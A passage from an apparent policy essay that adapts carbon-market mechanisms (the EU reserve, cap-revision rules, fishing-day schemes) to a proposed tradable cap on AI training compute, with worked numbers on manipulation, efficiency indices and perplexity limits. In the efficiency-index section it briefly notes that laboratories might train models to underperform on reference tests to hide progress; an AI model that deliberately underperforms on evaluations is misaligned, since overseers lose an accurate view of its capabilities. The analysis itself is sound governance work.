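The reserve held 400 million allowances on 1 January 2026 and, on the published schedule, will take in another 247 million during the year. Under the old limit, those 247 million would become invalid in January 2027. If the new limit is in force by then, the reserve will keep them all, and some could return to the market later.

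A larger revision, proposed in July, is still under negotiation. ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) sets out the main changes. From 2028 the reserve would take in at most 12% of the count instead of 24%. Releases would begin gradually, so at a count of 390 million the reserve would release 10 million allowances instead of the full 100 million. From 2029 all the thresholds would fall by 4% a year because the cap is also falling. EU leaders want an agreement by the end of March 2027, though Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported in November that the wider reform was getting weaker.

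Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026), in *Out of balance*, calculate that a 4% decline would be too slow. When the reserve started in 2019, the cap was about 125% above the upper threshold. Under the proposal, the cap would be 10% above the threshold in 2030 and 40% below it in 2040. Firms could then save more allowances than a whole year's cap before the reserve withdrew much. The researchers expect the lower intake rate to do little harm if emissions follow their projection, because the count would mostly stay in the range where the reserve takes in the whole excess anyway. But if emissions fell faster, as they have before, a 12% rate without cancellation could let a new surplus build up.

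### What the reserve did to prices and emissions

The carbon price rose from about €8 to about €25 during 2018. That year lawmakers adopted a reform that doubled the reserve's planned intake rate from 12% to 24% and added the cancellation rule. The reserve had not yet taken in any allowances, so traders must have been reacting to the scarcity they expected. Under the original design, a firm that looked far enough ahead had little reason to pay more, because the reserve would eventually have returned everything it took, but the cancellation rule made the reduction permanent.

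The reform also made the cap fall faster from 2021, so the reserve cannot explain the whole rise, let alone the price of €79.11 that S&P Global reported on 17 July 2026.

Economists have tried to isolate the reserve's effect on emissions with models of European power stations and industry, but these models could not have predicted it with much precision. Bruninx, Ovaere and Delarue (2020), in *The long-term impact of the market stability reserve on the EU emission trading system*, found that the reserve and the faster decline of the cap would together cut total future emissions by more than half. Osorio and colleagues (2021), in *Reviewing the Market Stability Reserve in light of more ambitious EU ETS emission targets*, estimated that the rules of the time would cancel 5.1 billion allowances. Under other settings, the estimate ranged from 2.6 to 7.9 billion, depending mostly on the thresholds.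 Intake rates above 12% added little to cancellations and made the yearly withdrawals fluctuate.

### Emissions that reappear elsewhere

Under a fixed cap, subsidising wind farms does not reduce total emissions, because the coal stations that run less sell their spare allowances and somebody else uses them. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another.

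Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, showed that the reserve changes this for a time. If a subsidy saves 50 million tonnes this year and nobody else changes their emissions yet, firms have 50 million more allowances in circulation. As long as the total in circulation stays above 1,096 million, the reserve takes in 24% of what remains of the extra each year. It takes in 12 million in the first year, then 9.1, 6.9, 5.3 and 4.0 million, or about 37 million over five years. If those allowances push the reserve above its limit and become invalid, three-quarters of the saving is permanent. If the total in circulation then drops below 833 million, withdrawals stop, and firms can emit the other 13 million tonnes.

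The count of allowances in circulation is now between 833 and 1,096 million, and in that range each extra allowance in circulation means one fewer at auction. The whole saving can therefore become permanent. But an environmental group that buys an allowance and cancels it today achieves nothing in the short run, because the count falls by one and the reserve withdraws one fewer. The group would do better to hold the allowance and cancel it once the count has fallen below 833 million.

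*An Endogenous Emissions Cap Produces a Green Paradox* (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2021) describes how announcing a policy to cut demand for allowances in the distant future can raise total emissions. Firms expect allowances to be cheaper by then, so they save fewer today and emit more. Suppose a plan to close coal stations in fifteen years leads firms to save 30 million fewer allowances now. With the same five years of withdrawals at 24%, the reserve takes in about 22 million fewer, and the cap is looser by that amount. The reserve may have stopped withdrawing allowances by the time the coal stations close. If so, other firms use the allowances that the closures free up, and total emissions end up about 22 million tonnes higher than if the government had done nothing.

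Both effects would appear in a compute market. If a laboratory stopped training for a year on safety grounds and sold its allowances, its competitors would train with them. If legislators announced in 2028 that a per-run ceiling would apply from 2030, laboratories saving allowances for very large runs would have reason to carry out those runs in 2029. They would then hold fewer saved allowances at the count, so the reserve would withdraw fewer allowances just after the surge in training.

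### Reading a bank of compute allowances

The EU formula assumes that large savings mean weak demand. This was broadly true in Europe after the financial crisis, but laboratories would have other reasons to save.

In the earlier compute example, the regulator issues 10,000 allowances a year. Suppose it also has a reserve with an upper threshold of 3,000, a lower threshold of 1,000 and the EU's 24% intake. If laboratories use 6,000 allowances in the first year and save 4,000, the regulator auctions 960 fewer the next year. Whether this reduction is sensible depends on why the laboratories saved allowances.

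| Reason for saving | Likely price | Likely holders | Effect of withholding 960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand for training | Low | Many laboratories | Removes part of a real surplus |
| One laboratory plans a very large run | High | That laboratory | Leaves competitors with fewer allowances |
| Laboratories expect better algorithms | High | Many laboratories | Offsets about a third of the gain from waiting |

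Withdrawing allowances is right when demand is weak, but a rate of 24% is too slow. If laboratories again needed only 6,000 allowances, their savings would reach 7,040 by the end of the second year, even with 960 withheld. If demand then tripled to 18,000, laboratories could use those savings and the 8,310 allowances on sale in the third year, a total of 15,350, which is over 50% more than the cap.

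Withdrawing allowances does little to stop a planned large run, because the laboratory already owns the allowances it needs and the regulator withholds them only from future auctions. The withdrawal raises the price its competitors face and the value of its own stock. To keep the industry's total at 10,000 in the second year, the regulator would have to withhold all 4,000, leaving everyone else to bid for 6,000. That may be right if the cap is meant to limit each year's total, but a per-run ceiling or a limit on holdings deals more directly with the danger of a large run.

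When laboratories save allowances because they expect better algorithms, the regulator should withdraw far more than the formula requires. With *g* = 3, 4,000 saved allowances provide as much effective compute next year as 12,000 would this year. The regulator would have to withhold 2,667 allowances from auctions to cancel that gain, rather than the 960 the formula requires. This would also leave fewer allowances for laboratories that had saved nothing. The shrinkage rule described earlier would instead reduce the compute that each saved allowance covers, so the correction would fall on the laboratories that saved.

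A regulator could often tell these cases apart by using the registry to see who holds the allowances and auctions to see the price, whereas a fixed formula based only on the total never could. The evidence would be weaker if several laboratories planned large runs at once, because that would look much like a general expectation of better algorithms.

Releasing allowances from the reserve could do more harm than withdrawing them from the market. Suppose one laboratory uses 3,500 saved allowances for the largest training run in history, and total savings fall from 4,000 to 500. Under an EU-style rule, the regulator would treat the low total as a sign of scarcity and sell extra allowances. This would permit more training just after that run, perhaps before anyone had finished testing the model.

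### How one laboratory could move the trigger

In the EU, a firm would have to keep about 10 million allowances it would otherwise have used, worth roughly €800 million at July's price, to raise the latest count by 1%. Few firms could do this, and they would share any gain with all other allowance holders. A market with five or ten large developers is easier to manipulate.

Suppose savings are heading for 2,900 allowances at the end of December, just below the upper threshold of 3,000. A laboratory that will still own 2,000 allowances postpones part of a training run until January, which leaves another 200 in circulation on the day of the count. The total rises to 3,100, so the regulator withholds 100. If laboratories will use about 10,000 allowances next year and the price elasticity is 0.5, as in the earlier examples, this 1% cut in supply raises the price by about 2%. At $1.5 million per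 allowance, delaying part of the run by a few weeks adds about $60 million to the value of the laboratory's 2,000 allowances.

The gain would be much larger under the EU's original formula, which withheld allowances equal to a percentage of the whole count once it passed 833 million. A compute regulator that copied that rule would withhold 720 allowances when the count went from 3,000 to 3,001, raising the price by about 16% and the value of the laboratory's holdings by about $480 million. The EU removed this jump in 2023.

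A laboratory that expects to buy allowances has the opposite incentive. If savings would otherwise be 1,050 and the regulator releases 1,000 allowances whenever they fall below 1,000, the laboratory can trigger a release by using 60 spare allowances on training it barely needs. On the earlier figures, this costs it about $120 million in allowances and chips. The extra supply lowers next year's price by about 17%, which saves the laboratory $780 million if it plans to buy 3,000 allowances. The rule therefore rewards training of little value and then allows 1,000 more units of compute.

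Gradual release removes most of this reward, since a count of 990 would release only ten allowances. The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026) reports that the EU has adopted gradual release for its second carbon market, where it will begin below 260 million allowances. A compute regulator could also use average savings over the whole year instead of the total on one day. Using 200 allowances a month later would then change the average by only about 17. A laboratory that already planned to save allowances for a year could still influence the count, and no formula can easily stop it from considering that effect.

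### Adapting the reserve to compute

An automatic rule is worth copying, even though a regulator with discretion could respond better to companies' different reasons for saving allowances. Each decision to add or withhold allowances would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a few companies, which could all afford to lobby over it. A formula would at least move that lobbying to when legislators write the law. Legislators could include the allowance price in the formula, for example by withholding more when savings are high and the price is low, and by never releasing allowances soon after an unusually large training run.

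A compute regulator should also publish the count of saved allowances, although this would reveal more in a small market than it does in Europe. If there were five laboratories, each could subtract its own holdings and learn what the other four held together. A laboratory preparing a large run might dislike this, but the public would benefit because safety evaluators could see savings growing rapidly and know that someone may be about to train a much larger model. That warning may be more useful than the reserve's effect on supply.

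Cancellation matters even more for compute than for carbon. With *g* = 3, the 960 withheld allowances would, after three years, provide as much effective compute as about 25,900 first-year allowances, over two and a half times the original cap. The regulator should therefore immediately cancel the allowances it withdraws, as with those left unsold at a price floor. Any extra supply for emergencies would then have to come from within the current year's cap.

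The EU's timetable would be far too slow for AI training compute. Its reserve withdraws allowances between eight and twenty months after the count, with an average delay of fourteen months. At *g* = 3, each FLOP becomes 3.6 times as effective in that time. A laboratory could also save allowances for a large run and finish it before the auctions had fully adjusted. With only a few companies to track, the regulator could count holdings every month and change the next quarter's auction.

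Fixed thresholds would fail even sooner. An upper threshold of 3,000 is 30% of a cap of 10,000. If the cap doubled every year, the threshold would be only 7.5% of it by the third year, and a single delayed training run could trigger a withdrawal. If the regulator cut the cap to a third each year to offset better algorithms, the threshold would be 2.7 times the third year's cap, and the reserve would hardly ever withdraw allowances. The EU's proposed 4% adjustment already lags behind its carbon cap, which changes more slowly than these compute caps would. For compute, the law should define both thresholds as percentages of the current cap, so that they change with it.

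## Rules for revising the cap

Even if a reserve's thresholds move with the cap, someone has to decide how the cap moves. The EU's carbon cap falls by the same amount each year, and lawmakers revise that amount every few years. A compute regulator that copied this would withdraw a few per cent of the allowances each year, while better algorithms multiplied what developers could do with the rest.

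### What the revisions are for

A regulator might want to hold effective compute constant, let it grow at a chosen pace, or hold the risk from AI constant. The first two aims lead to the same formula. Effective compute is *q* × *K*, and efficiency *q* grows by a factor of *g* each year. If the regulator wants effective compute to grow by a factor of *h*, it must set

*K*ₜ₊₁ = (*h*/*g*) × *K*ₜ

If the regulator wants effective compute to grow by a factor of *h* each year, and algorithmic progress makes each unit of training compute *g* times as effective, it multiplies the cap by *h*/*g* each year. Holding effective compute constant means setting *h* to 1, so the regulator divides the cap by *g* every year. With *h* = 2 and *g* = 3, the cap falls by a third each year although effective compute doubles. The cap rises only if the regulator wants effective compute to grow faster than it would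 from algorithmic progress alone.

The formula takes *h* as given, but the right pace may change. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that the pace of AI progress should depend on what researchers learn about how hard it is to make AI systems share human aims.

No such formula can hold risk constant, because the same effective compute may be more dangerous in one laboratory than in another. Lifland and colleagues suggest that outside assessors could estimate each company's risk and enforce a maximum, for instance a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company just under that limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year and 45% over five years, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the monthly limit or treat it as temporary. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system if governments can run it well, but concede that risk estimates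 are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

A risk limit has one clear advantage over a cap in FLOP. It would reward a laboratory for choosing a safer training method that needed ten times as much compute, whereas a plain FLOP cap would require the laboratory to hold ten times as many allowances.

### Five years under different rules

The next table applies several rules over five years. The third row uses the EU's current reduction factor, with the first year's cap as the baseline.

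| Yearly change in the cap | Cap after five years, relative to the start | Effective compute if *g* = 2 | Effective compute if *g* = 3 | Effective compute if *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 4 | 1,024 | 33,000 | 249,000 | 102 million |
| None | 1 | 32 | 243 | 100,000 |
| Cut by 4.3% of the baseline | 0.785 | 25 | 191 | 78,500 |
| Divided by 2 | 0.031 | 1 | 7.6 | 3,125 |
| Divided by 3 | 0.004 | 0.13 | 1 | 412 |

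The EU's rule is hardly better than leaving the cap alone. It also times the cuts wrongly, because it removes the same number of allowances every year. Dividing the cap by three each year removes 67% of the original cap in the first year, 22% in the second and 7% in the third.

Dividing by *g* is the only rule in the table that holds effective compute level, but it requires very deep cuts, which some people who support "holding AI where it is" may not have in mind. If the regulator starts with 10,000 allowances of 10²⁴ FLOP and divides by three every year, it issues 41 in the sixth year. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took the equivalent of about 500 allowances, so the whole industry would have less than a tenth of the compute that one company used for one model. It would have to rely on better methods to match what it could do at the start.

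It would also be stricter than it looks if much of *g* depends on large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found. If only the 9% a year that does not depend on scale remained once runs shrank, dividing the cap by three each year for five years would reduce effective compute to less than 1% of its starting level.

### Fourfold growth in Plan A

Plan A lets compute production grow fourfold a year, as in the first row of the table. If training compute grew at that rate and algorithms kept improving at *g* = 3, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year. To hold effective compute to fourfold growth, the regulator could let the cap grow by only a third each year.

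The plan tries to avoid this by holding *g* down. Under the plan, governments watch all AI research, ban methods they consider unsafe, and steer companies towards improving models by using more compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes the plan as pausing software progress from about 2030 while the stock of compute grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the pause worked completely, *g* would be 1 and effective compute would grow at the same rate as compute.

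The opposite policy, in which governments stop adding chips and let algorithms improve slowly, can produce the same *h*, but the two policies have different consequences if the agreement collapses. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times faster. The build-up would therefore make the acceleration 25 times as fast if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. Companies would also have a stock of published methods that governments had forbidden them to use.

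Forethought is unsure which order is safer. It leans towards starting with slow software progress, because governments can add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips they already had. The case for Plan A's order is that larger models which reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than smaller ones with less transparent designs. Better algorithms could also leak to secret projects, whereas data centres cannot.

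### Fishing days

Fisheries have a long record of capping an input whose productivity rises. Many governments limit the days boats may fish instead of the weight of fish they may land. Owners then buy better sonar, satellite navigation and nets, and their boats catch more per day.

In 2019 the fisheries scientists Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed more than 50 estimates of this "technological creep" and found that fishing power rises by about 2% a year in the long run, enough to double in 35 years. At *g* = 3, algorithms improve by 2% in about a week. Fishing studies that covered only a few years tended to find faster gains than those that covered decades, which is a reason for caution about the highest estimates of *g*, several of which rest on two or three years of data.

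The Vessel Day Scheme adds a market to such a limit. Eight Pacific island countries, known as the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, and the territory of Tokelau use it to control tuna fishing by large net boats in their waters. They set a total of around 45,000 fishing days a year, divide it among themselves, trade days with one another and sell them to foreign fleets. The minimum price has been $8,000 a day since 2015. The governments' yearly income from the fishery rose from about $60 million in 2010 to roughly $500 million by the end of the decade.

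The scheme adjusts for differences in productivity only by boat length. A boat longer than 80 metres uses up one and a half days for each day it fishes, and a boat shorter than 50 metres uses up half a day. A compute regulator could likewise require more allowances per unit of compute for training methods known to be unusually efficient. But length is easy to see, and boats have also become more productive in ways the scheme doesn't correct for. Crews set out floating rafts that attract tuna, with buoys that report by satellite how many fish are underneath, so they spend less of each day searching.

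A fleet that pays at least $8,000 a day has a strong reason to invest in such equipment. Laboratories would have the same reason to invest in algorithms. At $1.5 million per allowance, a method that reduces the compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP by 10% saves $15 million. A cap could therefore push *g* above its past trend by drawing researchers into efficiency work, although smaller runs would make some methods less useful. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so a regulator should measure *g* again after the market opens.

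Errors in setting a cap are less serious in fisheries, because scientists regularly estimate how many tuna are left and governments can sell fewer fishing days if the number falls too far. An overfished stock can usually recover, but lowering a compute cap does not remove models that have already been trained.

### A schedule fixed in advance

With a fixed schedule, the regulator publishes every year's cap at the start. Developers can plan data centres around it, and a laboratory cannot change the cap by revealing or hiding information. But any error in the assumed *g* compounds.

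Suppose the regulator divides the cap by two every year when it should divide by three. After five years, effective compute is 7.6 times its target. To return to the target in the sixth year, the regulator must offset both the accumulated error and that year's progress, which means dividing the cap by about 23. Companies that had expected a cut of 50% would face a cut of 96%. No legislature is likely to do this, so an early underestimate would probably become permanent.

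The American AI diffusion rule of January 2025 was the closest any government has come to setting a schedule of compute quotas. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none, and all other countries faced limits. American cloud companies also had to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States.

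Each country in the middle tier could import chips equivalent to about 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027, or twice as many if its government signed a security agreement with the United States. Companies with special approval had separate, larger limits. The rule measured these quotas in processing performance instead of numbers of chips, so better hardware would not have loosened them. It made no adjustment for improvements in algorithms, and it set a single quota for all three years even though the industry was growing fast. By late 2026, the largest known data centre had 30 times the processing performance allowed by a country's basic quota.

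Soon after the rule was published, Rhodium Group warned that the caps might become obsolete as AI changed. On 20 January, a week after publication, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price. Rhodium's analysts expected other developers to adopt DeepSeek's methods and build still larger models, and did not conclude that compute had stopped mattering.

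The rule's other main limit did move. It required a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted any model less powerful than the best open-weight one, because controlling a model achieves little once anyone can download a better one. If a safety limit were revised this way, though, any open-weight developer in the world could loosen it by publishing a stronger model. With open-weight models six to seven months behind in at least some capabilities, the exemption would have covered most closed models after a similar delay.

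The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The quotas are therefore no evidence of how such limits work in practice, but they show that a government can write them in a few months and that its successor can abandon them as quickly.

### Revisions left to negotiators

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, sets no schedule or formula for revising its thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The parties could change them during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues keep the council small partly so that changes need few signatures.

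They also acknowledge that better algorithms and data will make the upper threshold less strict before anyone signs. If negotiations lasted three years at *g* = 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP achieves at the outset. To keep the same limit on capability, negotiators would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP and probably reduce the monitored range too. Once in force, the agreement would restrict algorithm research to try to keep *g* close to 1. If that worked, the thresholds would rarely need to change.

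Plan A has even less procedure. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, cites an episode in which a Chinese company makes progress on models that learn while they work. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators think it is fine, and the two presidents threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critic argues that countries would hesitate to give each other the power to destroy their data centres without an agreed way to settle disputes like this. One of the scenario's writers replied that the team had considered more structure and decided against it, and that public research plus case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present. This would be a serious gap in a tradable cap, because traders would have to guess the result of each negotiation before they could price next year's allowances.

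### An index of efficiency

A regulator could avoid compounding errors by measuring *q* every year. It would choose a reference level of performance, such as a fixed score on private tests, and record how much compute laboratories need to reach it. If that amount falls from 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, efficiency has risen 2.5-fold. To keep effective compute constant, the regulator would divide the cap by 2.5. The measurement should exclude distilled models.

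The results would arrive late, but a constant delay does limited harm. If the cap always reflects last year's efficiency, effective compute stays at about *g* times its target, and the regulator can allow for this by setting the first cap lower.

A more serious problem is that laboratories have a reason to hide progress. Suppose five equal laboratories use all their allowances, and one discovers a method that triples its efficiency.

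| What happens | Effective compute of the discoverer | Effective compute of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory hides the method | 3 | 1 |
| It reports the method, and the index follows average efficiency | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| It reports the method, and the index follows the best efficiency | 1 | 0.33 |
| As above, but rivals also learn the method | 1 | 1 |

In every case the discoverer does best by keeping the method secret. Its rivals also lose if the regulator learns of the method but they don't, so nobody in the industry has a reason to report it. Soviet planners had the same problem with factories, which economists call the ratchet effect. A manager who beat one year's target received a higher one the next, so many managers held back production.

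AI laboratories might publish less, keep their best models for internal use, or train models to do badly on the reference tests. Each could lead to a wrong cap and would also make it harder for outsiders to judge the danger.

If the index follows the best method, a laboratory with 2,000 allowances would lose 1,333 of them by reporting a threefold improvement in efficiency, which gives it a reason to hide the improvement. An allowance market partly protects the regulator against this. The regulator already knows how much compute a developer surrendered allowances for, so it only needs to test the finished model to estimate efficiency. Auditors could also read the training code. The regulator could reward early disclosure with extra allowances, but a reward large enough to work would undo part of the cut.

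The last row of the table suggests a stronger remedy, which is to make laboratories publish all their methods, as the AI Futures Project wants. A discovery would then give its discoverer no lead, and the index would cancel the gain for everyone. Laboratories would have little commercial reason to look for more efficient methods, so *g* might fall. That would suit a government that wants to slow AI, but the requirement would also deter research into models that are cheaper and use less energy, and secret projects abroad could use the published methods without obeying the cap.

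### The price of allowances

Economists have proposed using the allowance price to revise carbon caps, because the price combines what thousands of firms know about the cost of cutting emissions. Larry Karp and Christian Traeger call their version a "smart cap", in which the number of allowances depends on their market price under a rule known in advance.

Suppose a regulator issues 100 allowances when the price is €60 and one fewer for every euro below that (the figures are invented). Wind turbines then get cheaper, which would lower the price to €40 if the number of allowances stayed at 100. Under the rule, if demand falls by one allowance for every euro that the price rises, the market settles at 90 allowances and €50. Cheaper turbines therefore reduce emissions as well as the price, without a new law. Karp and Traeger add that innovations last and spread slowly, so the best carbon price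 should vary more with emissions than the usual estimates of climate damage suggest.

The rule works because a cheaper way to cut emissions lowers the price. A better training algorithm, however, could move the price of a compute allowance in either direction. The price equals the value of one more FLOP. A better algorithm gets more effective compute from that FLOP, but it also gives the laboratory more effective compute in total, so each further unit may be worth less. The price rises if 1% more effective compute lowers the value of a further unit by less than 1%, and falls if the drop is more than 1%.

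| How the value of training depends on effective compute *E* | Allowance price after efficiency triples under a fixed cap |
|---|---|
| Proportional to √*E* | Rises by 73% |
| Proportional to the logarithm of *E* | Unchanged |
| Falls short of a maximum by 1/*E* | Falls by 67% |

The last row uses the form of Bornstein and Bedi's formula for a model's loss, with *k* = 1 and effective compute in place of FLOP. Their formula and the earlier square-root example are both reasonable guesses, but they give opposite answers.

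If the square-root version is right, a smart cap copied from carbon markets would do harm. An algorithm that had already tripled effective compute would raise the allowance price from $1.5 million to $2.6 million, and the regulator would respond by issuing more allowances. The regulator could instead issue fewer when the price rises. But the price also rises when investors become more optimistic or chips get cheaper, neither of which changes what a FLOP can do, and the regulator couldn't identify the cause from the price alone.

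Karp and Traeger's design also needs an estimate of how much damage each quantity of pollution does. Climate economists can calculate one, though they disagree about the figure. Nobody has a comparable estimate for training compute.

William Pizer and Brian Prest showed in a 2020 article that a market where firms can save and borrow allowances can respond well to new information if the regulator updates the cap regularly. Firms expect the next revision, so today's price already reflects it, and they adjust before the regulator acts. A tax fixed for the current year cannot adjust to expected revisions in this way. The market's advantage shrinks if revisions follow political accidents instead of evidence, because firms then react to the accidents too.

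That argument depends on free trading between years, which is risky for compute because a saved allowance can train a more capable model later. If allowances could be saved for only a few months, laboratories could respond to an expected cut in the cap only by training slightly earlier or later. Announcing a stricter cap for next year might then cause a rush of training this year.

### Measured capability

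A regulator could look at what models can do instead of at compute efficiency. In the second of Lifland and colleagues' four options, the government would measure the capabilities of frontier models and use the results to adjust the minimum shares of compute for outside customers and published safety work. They suggest using an overall score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and adding private tests that companies could not train for. Outside organisations would also test unreleased models.

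To turn such a score into a cap, the regulator must convert index points into compute. Suppose it wants the index to rise by at most 10 points a year, but the index rises by 15. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 8 points (again, invented figures), the regulator would divide the next cap by an additional 10^(5/8), or about 4.2, to offset the extra 5 points. If a tenfold increase adds 12 points, the factor is only 2.6. An error in this conversion matters less than an error in a fixed schedule, because the regulator can detect it at the next measurement.

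Measures of capability also capture gains from better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which a count of training compute partly misses. But capability can be measured only once the model exists, and different measures can disagree. IFP, an American think tank, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed its Mythos models on a new and higher trend, while Epoch AI's did not yet show any acceleration. A regulator would have cut the cap if it used Anthropic's benchmarks but not if it used Epoch AI's.

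IFP itself prefers thresholds to continuous adjustment. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. A company that passed the threshold would face incentives to move compute and staff to safety research or to spreading existing capabilities. AI progress below the threshold could be much faster than today's. In the formula, *h* would be unlimited until the threshold and then fall sharply, so allowances would be worth little until shortly before the limit began to bind.

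Another of Lifland and colleagues' options needs no measurement. Companies could use a model for AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. The limit moves forward automatically as more models become eligible. The rule lengthens each step in which AI helps to build better AI, but it does not cap capability.

### Limits on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a more precise measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that scaling laws describe. He published OpenAI's figures, although they help competitors, and proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. One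 possible condition for crossing a limit is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's expectation that new transformative capabilities will appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

A limit on perplexity acts like a per-run compute ceiling that tightens as algorithms improve, without anyone having to estimate *g*. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given perplexity, so the compute they may use before they hit the limit falls by a factor of *g* a year. The proposal's critics do not discuss this advantage. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute, because much recent progress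 seems to come from efficiency.

Perplexity measures only the gains from pretraining, though. According to Mowshowitz, the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the models improved greatly through reasoning and other training done after pretraining. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

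Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, because models split text into pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.70 each, and another splits it into 1,600 with an average loss of 0.57. The second looks closer to a limit of 0.55, but both have a total loss of about 910. Measuring loss per word or per character solves this, and several OpenAI employees quickly replied to Davidmanheim and others that the adjustment was easy.

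On 2 December, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) replied with two further objections in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. First, companies could raise a model's perplexity without making it much less useful. In an extreme case, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. Auditors would notice that, but perhaps not a subtler change to the training data or the way a model splits text. Second, the limit would create an overhang of better methods that researchers had found but could not use, and someone might steal them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover suggest limiting progress in pretraining algorithms as well.

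Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, even in its simplest form. They see delay as valuable unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good, and a first standard could be improved as people found loopholes. But they think it plausible that developers could build a superhuman AI researcher from existing pretrained models with later training alone. If so, a pretraining limit adopted now would come too late to prevent it.

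### Limits on shares of compute

Larsen and Dean's limit on capabilities research is 15% of each company's compute and doesn't depend on perplexity or benchmarks. A company with total compute *C* that may use a share *s* for research has a research cap of *K* = *s* × *C*. Its effective research compute grows with both *C* and *g*.

The world's computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a company's total compute grows at that rate, the share must fall from 15% to 5.8% after a year to keep its research compute constant. To keep effective compute constant at *g* = 3, the share must fall to 1.9% after one year and 0.25% after two. Larsen and Dean do not propose these reductions, and their website shows the share as a slider between faster and slower progress. They want governments to use the year that a fixed 15% share would gain them to agree on something more durable.

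Measurement error limits how far a share can usefully be lowered. Larsen and Dean believe that thorough auditing could limit the error in the disclosures to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. They are especially concerned about companies using outside compute or labelling capabilities research as something else. If the 6% refers to all compute, a company reporting 15% might really use 21%, which would weaken the limit but preserve most of its effect. With a limit of 1.9%, the same error would be about three times the permitted amount.

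The disclosures would make frequent revisions possible. Companies might publish one every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects they had classified as unrelated to capabilities. At *g* = 3, algorithms improve by about 4.3% in two weeks, which is the percentage the EU cuts from its carbon cap in a year.

### A schedule with regular corrections

A regulator could combine a published schedule with an efficiency index, so that developers know roughly what to expect and errors stop compounding. Let *ĝ* be the yearly improvement that the schedule assumes and *g*ₜ the improvement that the regulator measured over the past year. The rule would be

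*K*ₜ₊₁ = (*h*/*ĝ*) × (*ĝ*/*g*ₜ) × *K*ₜ

The first factor is the scheduled change, and the second corrects last year's error. Suppose *h* is 1, the schedule assumes 3 and the true figure is 4 every year. In the first year the regulator has no measurement yet, so it divides the cap by three, and effective compute is a third above the target. From then on it divides the cap by four, and effective compute stays at that level. Without corrections, effective compute would be 4.2 times the target after five years.

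The two *ĝ* terms cancel, so after the first year only the measured value matters. The schedule is still useful as a forecast, and the law can use it to limit sudden changes. For example, the law might let the index move the yearly divisor between 2 and 5, and require a separate decision for anything outside that range. A laboratory that hid an important discovery could then gain only a limited amount before triggering a closer review. But if *g* really did jump to 10, correction would be slower. With the divisor held at 5, effective compute would double every year until the separate decision was made.

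Quarterly steps would be easier for developers to adjust to than one large cut each January. Reducing the cap to a third of its level over a year would mean cutting it by about 24% every quarter. Developers in the middle of a long training run would need to keep the allowances they had set aside for it, or they might have to abandon the model halfway.

The per-run ceiling needs its own revision rule. The regulator could tie the ceiling to measured capability and use the efficiency index to adjust the total. If a model scored above the agreed level in tests of, say, automated AI research, the ceiling would drop at once, and the regulator would withhold the next quarter's allowances until it had examined the result. It would also have to decide what to do about allowances that laboratories had already bought.

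## Who may change the cap, and what allowance holders are owed

Suppose a laboratory expects to win a tenth of the 10,000 allowances every year, and buys about 79,000 H100s for roughly $2 billion to use those allowances. If the regulator then starts dividing the cap by three each year, the laboratory's share falls from 1,000 allowances in the first year to 333, 111 and 37 in the next three. Training would occupy only 37% of the chips' time over their four-year life. The laboratory can use the remaining time to serve customers, so it loses less than the owner of an unwanted coal station, but it would have bought fewer chips if it had known the cap would fall.

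A compute cap may need revising every year or every quarter, while companies commit money to chips and data centres several years ahead. Investors can plan around a cap that falls on a known path more easily than around a government that may change its mind. Carbon markets give some idea of how often this happens.

### How long the EU takes to change its carbon market

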